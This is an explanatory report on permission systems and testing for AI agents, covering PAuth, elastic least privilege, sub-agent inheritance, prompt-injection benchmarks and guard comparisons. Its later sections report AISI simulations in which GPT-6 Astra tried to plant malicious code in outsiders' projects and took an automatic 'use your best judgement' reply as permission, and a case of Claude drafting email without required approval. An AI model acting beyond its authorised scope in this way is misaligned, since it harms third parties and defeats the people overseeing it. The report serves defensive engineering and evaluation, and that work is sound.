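**PAuth**, from March 2026, checks the details of a request at the service that receives it. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, designed it as an alternative to OAuth, the usual way for people to let one online service act for them on another. An ordinary OAuth permission can let an agent make bank transfers, but it doesn't specify the amount or the recipient. A spending limit only partly solves this. If the user asks the agent to pay $100, a $500 limit would still let it pay $499.

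With PAuth, the user signs the task and the agent sends it to every service involved. Suppose the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account, if the balance is over $1,000. Chase's system works out what request it should receive:

1. A model at Chase translates the task into simple code. Ordinary software extracts the part that determines the transfer, including the condition about the balance.
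2. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi replies that it is $1,200 and signs the answer, so the agent can't alter it.
3. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and includes Citi's signed answer.
4. Chase checks the signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000, divides it by four and gets $300. The numbers match, so Chase makes the transfer.

If the agent had requested $301 or named a different recipient, Chase would have asked the user. In the researchers' tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks without asking the user and stopped all 634 altered calls. The user would still decide whether to allow each stopped call, but a specific payment that the user never requested is easier to judge than a general request for permission.

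PAuth requires every participating service to run a model and see the text of the user's task. It also assumes that the task is unambiguous and that the user reads it carefully before signing. These assumptions are realistic for a payment but not for an investigation. A task such as "Find out why the checkout is slow" doesn't specify which logs the agent should read, so PAuth would have little to compare the agent's requests with.

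### Deciding before the agent reads untrusted text

These four systems differ in when they make their decisions, which affects how an outsider could influence them:

| System | When it sets the rules | Can an outsider's text influence them? |
|---|---|---|
| Conseca | Before the agent starts | Only if the developer wrongly marked the text as trusted |
| Progent | Before the agent starts, then after some tool results | Yes, but loosening them needs approval |
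| AgenTRIM | At every step | Yes, through a summary of the agent's progress |
| PAuth | When the user submits the task | Only if the user signs a task that contains it |

A stranger's email can't affect rules that a model wrote before anyone opened the email. AgenTRIM's judge lacks this protection. It sees only a short summary of progress, not the agent's reasoning, but another model writes that summary partly from tool results, so hostile text in a result might affect the judge's decision.

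It isn't always possible to decide permissions early, because sometimes the untrusted text contains the task. If a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a manager's email, nobody can list the necessary permissions without reading the email. Conseca has to guess the permissions or refuse. Progent prompts a person for approval. PAuth lets the agent first look up a missing detail, such as an email address in a file, and add it to the task for the user to confirm. Progent and PAuth both rely on a person, but only for the part of the task that came from an outside source.

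All of this protection depends on the original request being trustworthy. A monitoring agent often starts from an automatic alert, and the alert may quote a log entry written by a website visitor. A model that generates rules from the full alert would then read untrusted text at the start. It would be safer to give the model only the type of alert and the name of the affected service.

### What the products lack

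Between April and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner compared research with practice by reviewing the 21 proposed systems and trying out five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes.

Much of the research addresses problems that the products leave to the user. Twelve of the 21 systems reduce the work of setting permissions, for example by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from the request. Eleven define their rules formally, so software can compare two policies, as Progent does. Twelve enforce their rules predictably, mostly with ordinary code. No system fully achieves all three aims, and none has a proof that its enforcement code is correct.

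Users of the commercial agents couldn't always tell whether they would get a prompt or a model would review the action instead. When the researchers set Claude to require approval for creating email drafts, it sometimes created one without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. In Codex, users could turn automatic review on or off, but only for all tools in a session at once.

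The products were better than the research systems at letting users change or withdraw permissions later. Only six of the 21 research systems clearly allowed this, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. But the products had gaps too. For example, the researchers found no way in the Claude Cowork app to withdraw a session's access to a folder once it had been granted.

The comparison covers what users could find in the agents' menus in May and June. It mostly leaves out rules in settings files, such as Codex's permission profiles, and the products may have changed since. Companies can use the research without waiting for vendors to adopt it. Shi and colleagues added Progent to existing agents with a few lines of code, or by routing the agent's traffic through a separate server. The second method requires no changes to the agent, but it can't control built-in tools that bypass the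 server.

### Temporary elevation

Suppose a monitoring agent finds that a checkout is slow because its server is running out of memory. A restart would fix the problem, but the agent's profile permits only reading and reporting. Adding restarts to the profile would let the agent restart servers in every later investigation too.

Temporary elevation gives an agent an extra permission for one job and then removes it. For example, an agent might ask for permission to restart a particular service within the next ten minutes. If a person or a fixed policy approves the request, the company's credential service issues a credential that covers only that restart and expires when the ten minutes are up. The agent then loses the permission even if it fails to give it back.

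OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization*, a guide to an open-source permission system, describes agents that start with no permissions and receive only what each task requires, such as the right to create a ticket in one project. This is practical when someone can tell from the task what the agent will need. Those needs are often hard to predict in an investigation, so a monitoring agent is better off with permanent permission to read ordinary logs and temporary permission to make changes.

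When a person has to approve the elevation, the prompt should use facts from the credential service, such as the task, the exact permission and what the agent has already read. Parkinson and colleagues warn against relying on the agent's own explanation, because an injected instruction may have shaped it.

### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed a more elaborate form of temporary elevation called elastic least privilege. An agent can obtain extra permissions without asking a person each time, but it pays for them from a limited allowance. The scheme has five parts:

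- The **baseline** is what the agent may do at any time. For the monitoring agent, this could be reading the website's logs.
- The **envelope** is the most that the agent can obtain without a change of policy. Its owner might include reading the checkout's configuration, restarting the checkout and reading customer records.
- The **ceiling** is a list of actions and combinations that the company's security staff prohibit, whatever the owner has put in the envelope.
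- A **lease** is the time limit on an extra permission. More powerful permissions have shorter leases. In the paper's example, the agent can hold permission to read something for up to 60 minutes and to change something for up to 20.
- The **budget** is the agent's allowance. In the example, it holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units per minute. If it runs out, the agent loses all its extra permissions at once.

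The price of a permission depends on its power and on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. The paper gives permission to read a weight of 1 and permission to write a weight of 3. It multiplies the total weight of the extra permissions by *s*:

*s* = 1/(1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent already has. Under Meta's Rule of Two, that combination is untrusted text, sensitive data, and the ability to make changes or communicate externally:

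| Dangerous properties | φ | *s* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | Infinite, so the system refuses |

Suppose the company has removed customer data from the website's logs, and a separate reporting step sends the agent's messages. The logs still contain text from visitors, so the agent starts with one dangerous property. Its investigation could then go like this:

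| Request | Properties after the request | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Read the checkout's configuration | Untrusted text | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Restart the checkout as well | Untrusted text, ability to make changes | (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 |
| Read customer records as well | All three | Refused |

Permission to restart the checkout also doubles the rate for reading the configuration, from 1.5 to 3 units per minute. The agent therefore has a reason to diagnose the fault first. If it reads the configuration for six minutes and then holds both permissions for another six, the total is 9 + 72 = 81 units, compared with 240 for holding both for 20 minutes from the start.

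The full scheme counts repeated requests more heavily against the agent's budget. With the paper's settings, a second request straight after the first counts 25% more, and one made half an hour later counts 12.5% more. An agent that suddenly asks for many permissions, perhaps because of a prompt injection, soon reaches the limit of its budget, and its next request goes to the owner.

The refusal in the last row doesn't depend on the budget. The order of the requests matters, because the system would have refused the restart if the agent had read customer records first. Many companies' logs contain both customer data and text from outsiders, so their monitoring agents would start with two dangerous properties and could never get permission to restart anything. For these companies, a separate repair step with its own credential is still better.

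Elastic least privilege is a proposal that nobody has shown to work with real agents. The paper's figures come from a short simulation with settings that the researchers chose to illustrate the idea. In the simulation, an injected instruction makes an agent request access to one private code repository after another. The agent gets access to eight before its budget runs too low, and the ceiling stops it from publishing any of them. The budget limits how much an agent can access and for how long, but a leak may take only seconds. Irreversible actions should therefore be subject to the ceiling or need separate approval each time.

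The ceiling and the budget work even if the agent ignores the prices, provided that every permission goes through the credential service. An agent that found a forgotten password in a settings file could bypass the whole scheme. The limits also depend on correct labels. If someone fails to mark a log as sensitive, the agent could read it and still get permission to send its contents out.

It isn't clear whether prices would make agents more careful. Parkinson and colleagues found that labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Their experiment didn't test prices or a budget, so an agent might respond differently if overspending stopped its work. For now, the enforced limits are the more convincing part of the proposal.

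### What an agent keeps when its profile changes

Changing an agent's profile affects what it can do next but doesn't remove anything from its context. Suppose the monitoring agent reads a log entry containing an injected instruction to shut down a server. Its monitoring profile doesn't permit shutdowns, so nothing happens. If the harness then switches the same session to a repair profile, the instruction is still in the agent's context, and the agent can now follow it.

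Private data stays in the context too, so elastic least privilege keeps counting a dangerous property after the permission that introduced it expires. In the simulation, the agent loses access to the private repositories and tries again to publish code, and the system still blocks it.

The count returns to the baseline only when the session ends and the system discards the agent's context, including any saved memory. The agent can't start a new session itself to escape the restriction. A company that switches profiles without such a scheme should start the repair agent with a clean context and give it only the facts it needs, such as the service's name and the approved action.

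Old sessions can also keep old permissions. Michael and Roesner found that a new Claude Cowork session didn't receive permissions from earlier ones, but an earlier session still had its permissions when the user reopened it. It would be safer for permissions to expire when the user leaves a session, so that reopening it doesn't restore access along with the old data.

### What a sub-agent should inherit

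A monitoring agent may start a sub-agent to search one set of logs. The sub-agent should receive only the permissions it needs for that search and inherit all of its parent's restrictions. Otherwise, an agent that had read customer data and so couldn't send email could start a sub-agent without that restriction and have it send the email.

Surapani and colleagues recommend tracking who gave an agent its authority separately from where the information behind its request came from. A sub-agent may have valid authority to restart a server, but if the idea came from a visitor's text in a log, that text shouldn't be enough to justify the restart.

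In elastic least privilege, sub-agents share their parent's budget and its record of dangerous properties, so an agent can't get a larger budget by starting more sub-agents. If a sub-agent reads customer records, the resulting restrictions apply to the parent too, which makes sense because the sub-agent will probably report what it found. This can block legitimate work when a sub-agent reads something sensitive but returns only a harmless number.

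A company can also apply one policy to a group of agents. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on a coordinator and six specialist agents that handled work such as banking, travel and email. All the agents worked for the same user, so the researchers gave them one policy, which stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had previously succeeded. They suggest separate policies when agents work for different people or need very different permissions, as a monitoring agent and a repair agent do.

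## How is a profile tested before and after it is put to use?

A profile can contain both over-grants and under-grants, so a test has to check for both. A profile that blocks every action would pass any test that counts only stopped attacks.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured the automatic reviewers in three coding agents with two rates:

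Miss rate = out-of-scope actions allowed ÷ all out-of-scope actions attempted

False-block rate = authorised actions blocked ÷ all authorised actions attempted

A profile that refuses everything has a miss rate of 0% and a false-block rate of 100%, and one that allows everything has the reverse. Neither rate counts unneeded permissions that no agent tried to use during the test. To find those, someone has to compare the permissions the profile grants with the ones the tasks needed, as Noyan did.

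In their September 2026 review, Surapani and colleagues note that studies almost always leave out false denials. They recommend measuring these, along with several other costs:

- False denials are legitimate requests that the system refuses.
- User burden is the work the system makes for people. It should include the time they spend writing rules. In Yan's experiment, rules cut the number of prompts, but the total time people spent was not reliably lower once Yan counted the setup.
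- Delay is the time each check adds. A firewall decides in microseconds, but judging whether a request fits an agent's task may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds each, 300 tool calls would take an extra minute.
- Compatibility is how well the system works with the company's existing software for managing accounts and access.
- Audit is whether the records still show who authorised each action. The review cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments.

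It makes sense to start with tests that can't harm anything and give the agent real work only after the profile passes them.

### Fixed cases

The cheapest test is a list of requests with the correct answer to each. It doesn't need a model. A script sends each request to a test copy of the system and compares the result with the list. For the log watcher and the network tester, the list might begin like this:

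| Request | Log watcher | Network tester |
|---|---|---|
| Read the mail server's logs (not a target) | Allow | Refuse |
| Scan a listed target | Refuse | Allow |
| Scan the machine next to it, which is not listed | Refuse | Refuse |
| Scan a listed target after the test's end date | Refuse | Refuse |
| Add a comment to a ticket | Allow | Refuse |
| Delete somebody else's comment | Refuse | Refuse |

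The most useful test cases come in pairs that differ in one detail. In one of Surapani and colleagues' examples, a sub-agent is allowed to write a report to one folder and then tries to write somewhere else. The test checks that the system allows the first write and blocks the second. In another example, a user lets an agent query a database for an hour but withdraws permission after 45 minutes. Earlier queries must succeed, and a query at 50 minutes must fail. The tester also has to decide what should happen to a query that is running when the user withdraws permission.

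A file rule produces the same result every time, so running each case once is enough. The company can rerun all the cases whenever anyone edits the profile.

A failed case sometimes means the policy is unclear. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines 22 test runs in which a checker raised a false alarm. In 15 of them, the user had approved a recipient in ordinary prose, but the checker's list of permitted recipients didn't reflect that approval. The other seven came from ambiguous rules. In one, a customer moved five flight reservations to economy class, which includes fewer free bags. The checker treated the extra bags as chargeable, but the airline's policy didn't cover bags already booked.

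### Replaying past sessions

Fixed test cases cover only what their author thought of. Records of past sessions contain requests that agents made, and a script can submit those requests to a new profile without carrying them out. Someone still has to label each request as authorised or not.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues used this method on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They first gave each agent 128 tasks in a test environment, such as restarting services or deleting old files, and recorded what its automatic reviewer decided:

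| Product | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, so the table doesn't rank the products fairly. The researchers then replayed the same actions, changing one thing at a time. With a stronger model, Claude Code's reviewer missed only 1 of the 24 out-of-scope actions, compared with 10 in a repeat with the usual model. But the stronger model declined to judge any of the 197 requests that reached the reviewer's second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. A test that counted only misses would have shown a large improvement, because it would have left out the rise in false blocks from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 authorised actions.

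A better change was to add a sentence to each request stating which files or services the agent could modify. Misses fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20% to 26% for Codex, and false blocks fell to 2% or 3%. Most of the original errors came from missing rules. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a restriction that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old files without limiting the request to that user's own files. The added sentences contained the same rules the researchers used to label the actions, so these results show how well a reviewer can perform when someone has written out the rules in full.

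If a model makes the decisions, one replay is not enough. In three rounds, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions. Replay also can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal, so the researchers had the agents repeat all 128 tasks with the added sentences. In those 384 runs, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action.

### Observe-only mode

In observe-only mode, the agent does its current work while the harness records the actions a new profile would have refused but lets them proceed. AppArmor's complain mode does the same for ordinary programs. A reviewer then separates the actions the profile would have rightly stopped from the legitimate ones, which are under-grants to fix before the profile takes effect.

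A profile in observe-only mode gives no protection, so the old profile should stay in force until the new one is ready. An offensive-security agent's list of targets should never be in this mode on a live network, because it would record an attack on a stranger's machine without blocking it.

In each task, the record is most reliable up to the first action the profile would have refused. A real refusal might have made the agent stop or try another route, so the later actions might never have happened. Observe-only mode also reveals little about over-grants, since the harness has no refusal to record when the new profile permits an action. The company can look for permissions that no task used, although some of those may be for rare emergencies.

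### Simulated tasks with prompt injection

Ordinary work may never include an attack, so testers can add attacks with AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark that Shi and colleagues used to test Progent. According to *SecOPD* (2026), a recent version contains 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. AgentDojo measures how often the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run.

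AgentDojo's scores from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because models have changed so much. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a fixed attack succeeded 58.6% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, but only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, both without added defences. When a model already resists most attacks, it matters more whether a defence stops it from completing ordinary tasks. The DRIFT defence left the attack's success rate against Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.3% but reduced the share of tasks the model completed when not under attack from 70.2% to 45.6%.

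*CT0* (2026), a paper from October, compares several guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks, with two attacks on each:

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 64 | 23 of 32 |
| Guard model S1 | 4 of 64 | 13 of 32 |
| Guard model S2 | 2 of 64 | 22 of 32 |

A fourth guard, which matched fixed text patterns, stopped every attack. But with it the agent completed only 18 of its 64 tasks during attacks, compared with 42 without a guard. S2 let two attacks through, but with it the agent completed only one fewer task in the attack-free test, so S2 would be the better choice for many companies.

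In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026), only 1 of 43 attacks (2.3%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra with no defence. A filter that limited the agent to the tools its request called for stopped that attack with little downside. Adding a second model to judge each action didn't improve security, and 11.5% of legitimate tasks failed with it in place.

Flaws in a benchmark's design can also make its results wrong. Shaw audited an earlier benchmark and found that it counted 43 texts as attacks, though 39 of them had never reached the material the agent read. It also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's task required that tool. On the same recorded runs, this method gave an attack rate of 21.7%, while checking what the agent did with the tool gave 1.2%. Testers should therefore confirm that the agent read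 the hostile text, then check the recipient, file or query in each tool call.

A low attack success rate may also mean that the agent did very little. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its usual prompt, but the records showed that it often put off financial actions when details were missing. The researchers then told it to act without asking for clarification, to better distinguish resistance to attacks from inaction.

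### AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra

After agents in AISI's July tests attacked outsiders on the live internet, AISI needed a safe way to find out whether newer models would do the same. It tested GPT-6 Astra in simulation before OpenAI released it. Another model made up the result of every tool call, so the agent could attempt an attack without reaching any real person or system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the testers switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such activity, to measure what the model would attempt without intervention.

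For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, for up to 200 turns. In each scenario, the agent had a hard hacking exercise with a specified target, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Most scenarios began with a summary of previous work, like those a harness writes when a conversation becomes too long. Other models graded the results, using instructions that the researchers had checked against human judgement.

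The most serious outcome was an attempt to put malicious code into an outsider's software project. GPT-6 Astra attempted this in 29% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6%. GPT-5.5, which was tested on fewer scenarios, never did. The true rates may be higher, because some runs reached their limit while an attack was still in progress.

The researchers then took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of scope and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The most serious attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Yang, Zhou and colleagues also found that explicit limits helped. But 4 of 49 is about 8%, which is still far too high for an agent with real internet access.

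In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Nobody was there to answer, and the harness always sent an automatic message telling Astra to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs, Astra treated this message as permission. Anyone who runs agents unattended should test what the harness sends when nobody answers. A clear refusal would be safer than a general instruction to continue.

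The main weakness of the simulation is that Astra often noticed errors in it. Astra sometimes cited these errors to justify an attack, so it might attack less often in an environment it believed was real. But it also attacked targets it had described as probably real, and some of the errors it reported did not exist. In one case, it called a 64-character code fake because it had counted only 63 characters.

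In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results could be right, since AISI tested one narrow and difficult situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that a model with no observed failures is not necessarily reliable in every setting. A company therefore needs results from tasks like the ones its own agent will do.

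### How many runs are enough?

A few clean runs say little about an agent that only occasionally breaks its limits. If it does so with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent runs is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

In AISI's July incident, 10 of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions, so *p* was about 8.2%. At that rate, there is a 42.5% chance that ten runs would include no unsanctioned actions.

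The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate after a clean test. By the usual standard, this is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. A good approximation is 3 ÷ *n*:

| Runs | Chance of no violations if the rate is 10 in 122 | Upper limit on the rate if there are none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.5% | 26% |
| 30 | 7.7% | 9.5% |
| 122 | 0.003% | 2.4% |
| 300 | Almost zero | 1.0% |

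If AISI had seen no violations in 122 runs, the true rate could therefore still have been about 2.5%. At that rate, a company that ran 1,000 similar tasks a day would have about 25 violations a day.

An average over several models can be misleading. At the July rates, ten runs would have about a 10% chance of showing nothing with Mythos 5 (9 of 43 runs) and a 75% chance with GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of 35). The company should test the combination of model and harness it plans to use.

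The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's future work. Testers learn less from running one scenario five times than from running five scenarios once each.

Comparing two profiles can take more runs than finding a common fault in one. Shaw calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in attack success from 60% to 35% requires 62 attack scenarios for each version. Smaller differences require more. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that reports both attack success and task completion, has 314 to 742 attack runs for each task, spread over 12 to 19 models. Few companies could do this many runs for every profile, but they can do more runs where the result is least certain. AISI has released a tool called optstop that stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

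### Tests for offensive and monitoring profiles

For an offensive-security agent, the most important test is whether it stays on its targets. The tester can add decoys, which are machines that look useful to the agent but are out of scope. Any connection to a decoy counts as a violation, but an attack on one harms nobody because the tester owns it. One decoy could have a name similar to a target's, and another could accept a password that the agent will find on a target.

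One of AISI's scenarios lists two ranges of network addresses as in scope but excludes the machine that scores the exercise, whose address is inside one of those ranges. A profile that copied only the permitted ranges would allow the agent to attack the scoring machine. A decoy at an excluded address like this one would reveal the mistake.

The tester should also confirm that the agent can reach every listed target and run the agreed tools there, because an agent whose profile blocked all connections would avoid every decoy but be unable to do its job.

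For a monitoring agent, the main things to look for are unintended changes and leaked secrets. The tester can record the state of the test system before and after each investigation and compare the two. The only differences should be new tickets, comments and pages. Any other difference means the agent changed something it shouldn't have. The comparison also catches changes made by scripts.

To test for leaks, the tester can put a fake password and a fake customer record in the logs, then search for them in everything the agent sends out, including queries, chat messages and tickets. An exact search won't find a customer's details if the agent has rephrased them, so a person should also read a sample of the messages.

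The test system should also have a fault whose cause is in an unexpected place, such as a recent change to a partner's connection. If the agent can't find the cause, the tester needs to check whether the profile withheld the relevant log or the agent reasoned badly.

### Testing each layer alone

When an attack fails, the model may have refused to attempt it, the harness may have blocked it, or a firewall may have stopped it later. A single attack rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) sorts results into four outcomes: the model refuses, the model delivers some of the malicious content, the software around the model intercepts the attack, or the attack gets through.

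A backup layer may have almost nothing to do while the layers before it work. In Shaw's test, GPT-5.6 Terra resisted 42 of the 43 attacks without help, so the evidence that the tool filter works comes from one case. Noyan's rules against dangerous combinations seemed to have no effect when the classifier ran first, but they blocked many legitimate tasks without it.

The tester therefore has to check each backup layer with the earlier ones switched off. A script can take the model's place and send forbidden tool calls straight to the harness. The tester can then disable the harness's checks and run the same commands in the sandbox. Finally, the tester can try forbidden connections with only the outer firewall in place. These tests need an isolated copy of the system with no real credentials, because they remove protections.

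The tester should send permitted requests through each layer as well. Otherwise, the company might not discover that the backup stops ordinary work until the first layer has failed. A final run with every layer on checks that they work together.

### Limited live use

No simulation includes everything people will ask an agent to do, so the first live tasks should be few and easy to reverse. A log watcher might start with one product's logs and send its reports to a single team. A network tester might start with one target while the owner's staff watch.

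During this period, the company can measure prompts, delays, refusals and completed tasks under real conditions. Somebody should review a sample of the permitted actions as well as the refused ones to find permissions that are too broad. Where people have to approve work, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often they do so without opening the available evidence.

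The company should decide beforehand what would justify wider use and what would end the trial. Three hundred varied tasks without an incident would suggest a violation rate below about 1%. That may be acceptable for misdirected tickets but not for deleted databases. A single attempt to reach an out-of-scope system is a good reason to stop and investigate, even if the firewall blocked it, because it shows what the agent would do if the firewall failed.

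### When to test again

A test result applies only to the combination that produced it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends publishing security results with the versions of the model and harness, and the permissions in force. If a company keeps the same details for its own tests, it can tell when a result is out of date:

| What changed | What could go wrong | Tests to repeat |
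|---|---|---|
| The model | The agent may try actions that the old model never tried | Simulated tasks and limited live use |
| A tool | The tool may offer a new way to do something the rules forbid | Fixed cases with new entries, then simulated tasks |
| A data source | The new data may contain secrets or text from outsiders | Prompt injection and planted secrets |
| A rule in the profile | It may override or conflict with another rule | Fixed cases and replay |

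AISI's results for the three OpenAI models show why a newer model needs its own test, even if it comes from the same company and the profile hasn't changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends recalibrating when the workload changes significantly. An agent that has only explained failed builds may need a new test before it investigates customer complaints, even if it uses the same tools.

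People may forget to retest, especially if an agent can install its own tools. Surapani and colleagues suggest tying the agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its model, instructions, tools and memory. Any change to these would invalidate the credentials until somebody authorised the new configuration. Memory changes constantly in many agents, so a company would probably have to leave it out of the fingerprint or accept frequent interruptions.

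Mistakes found in live use should go into the list of fixed test cases. If the log watcher couldn't read the backup server's logs during an outage, the list should include a case that checks whether the corrected profile allows this. Whoever edits the profile next year may not remember the outage, but the test will fail if they remove the permission.
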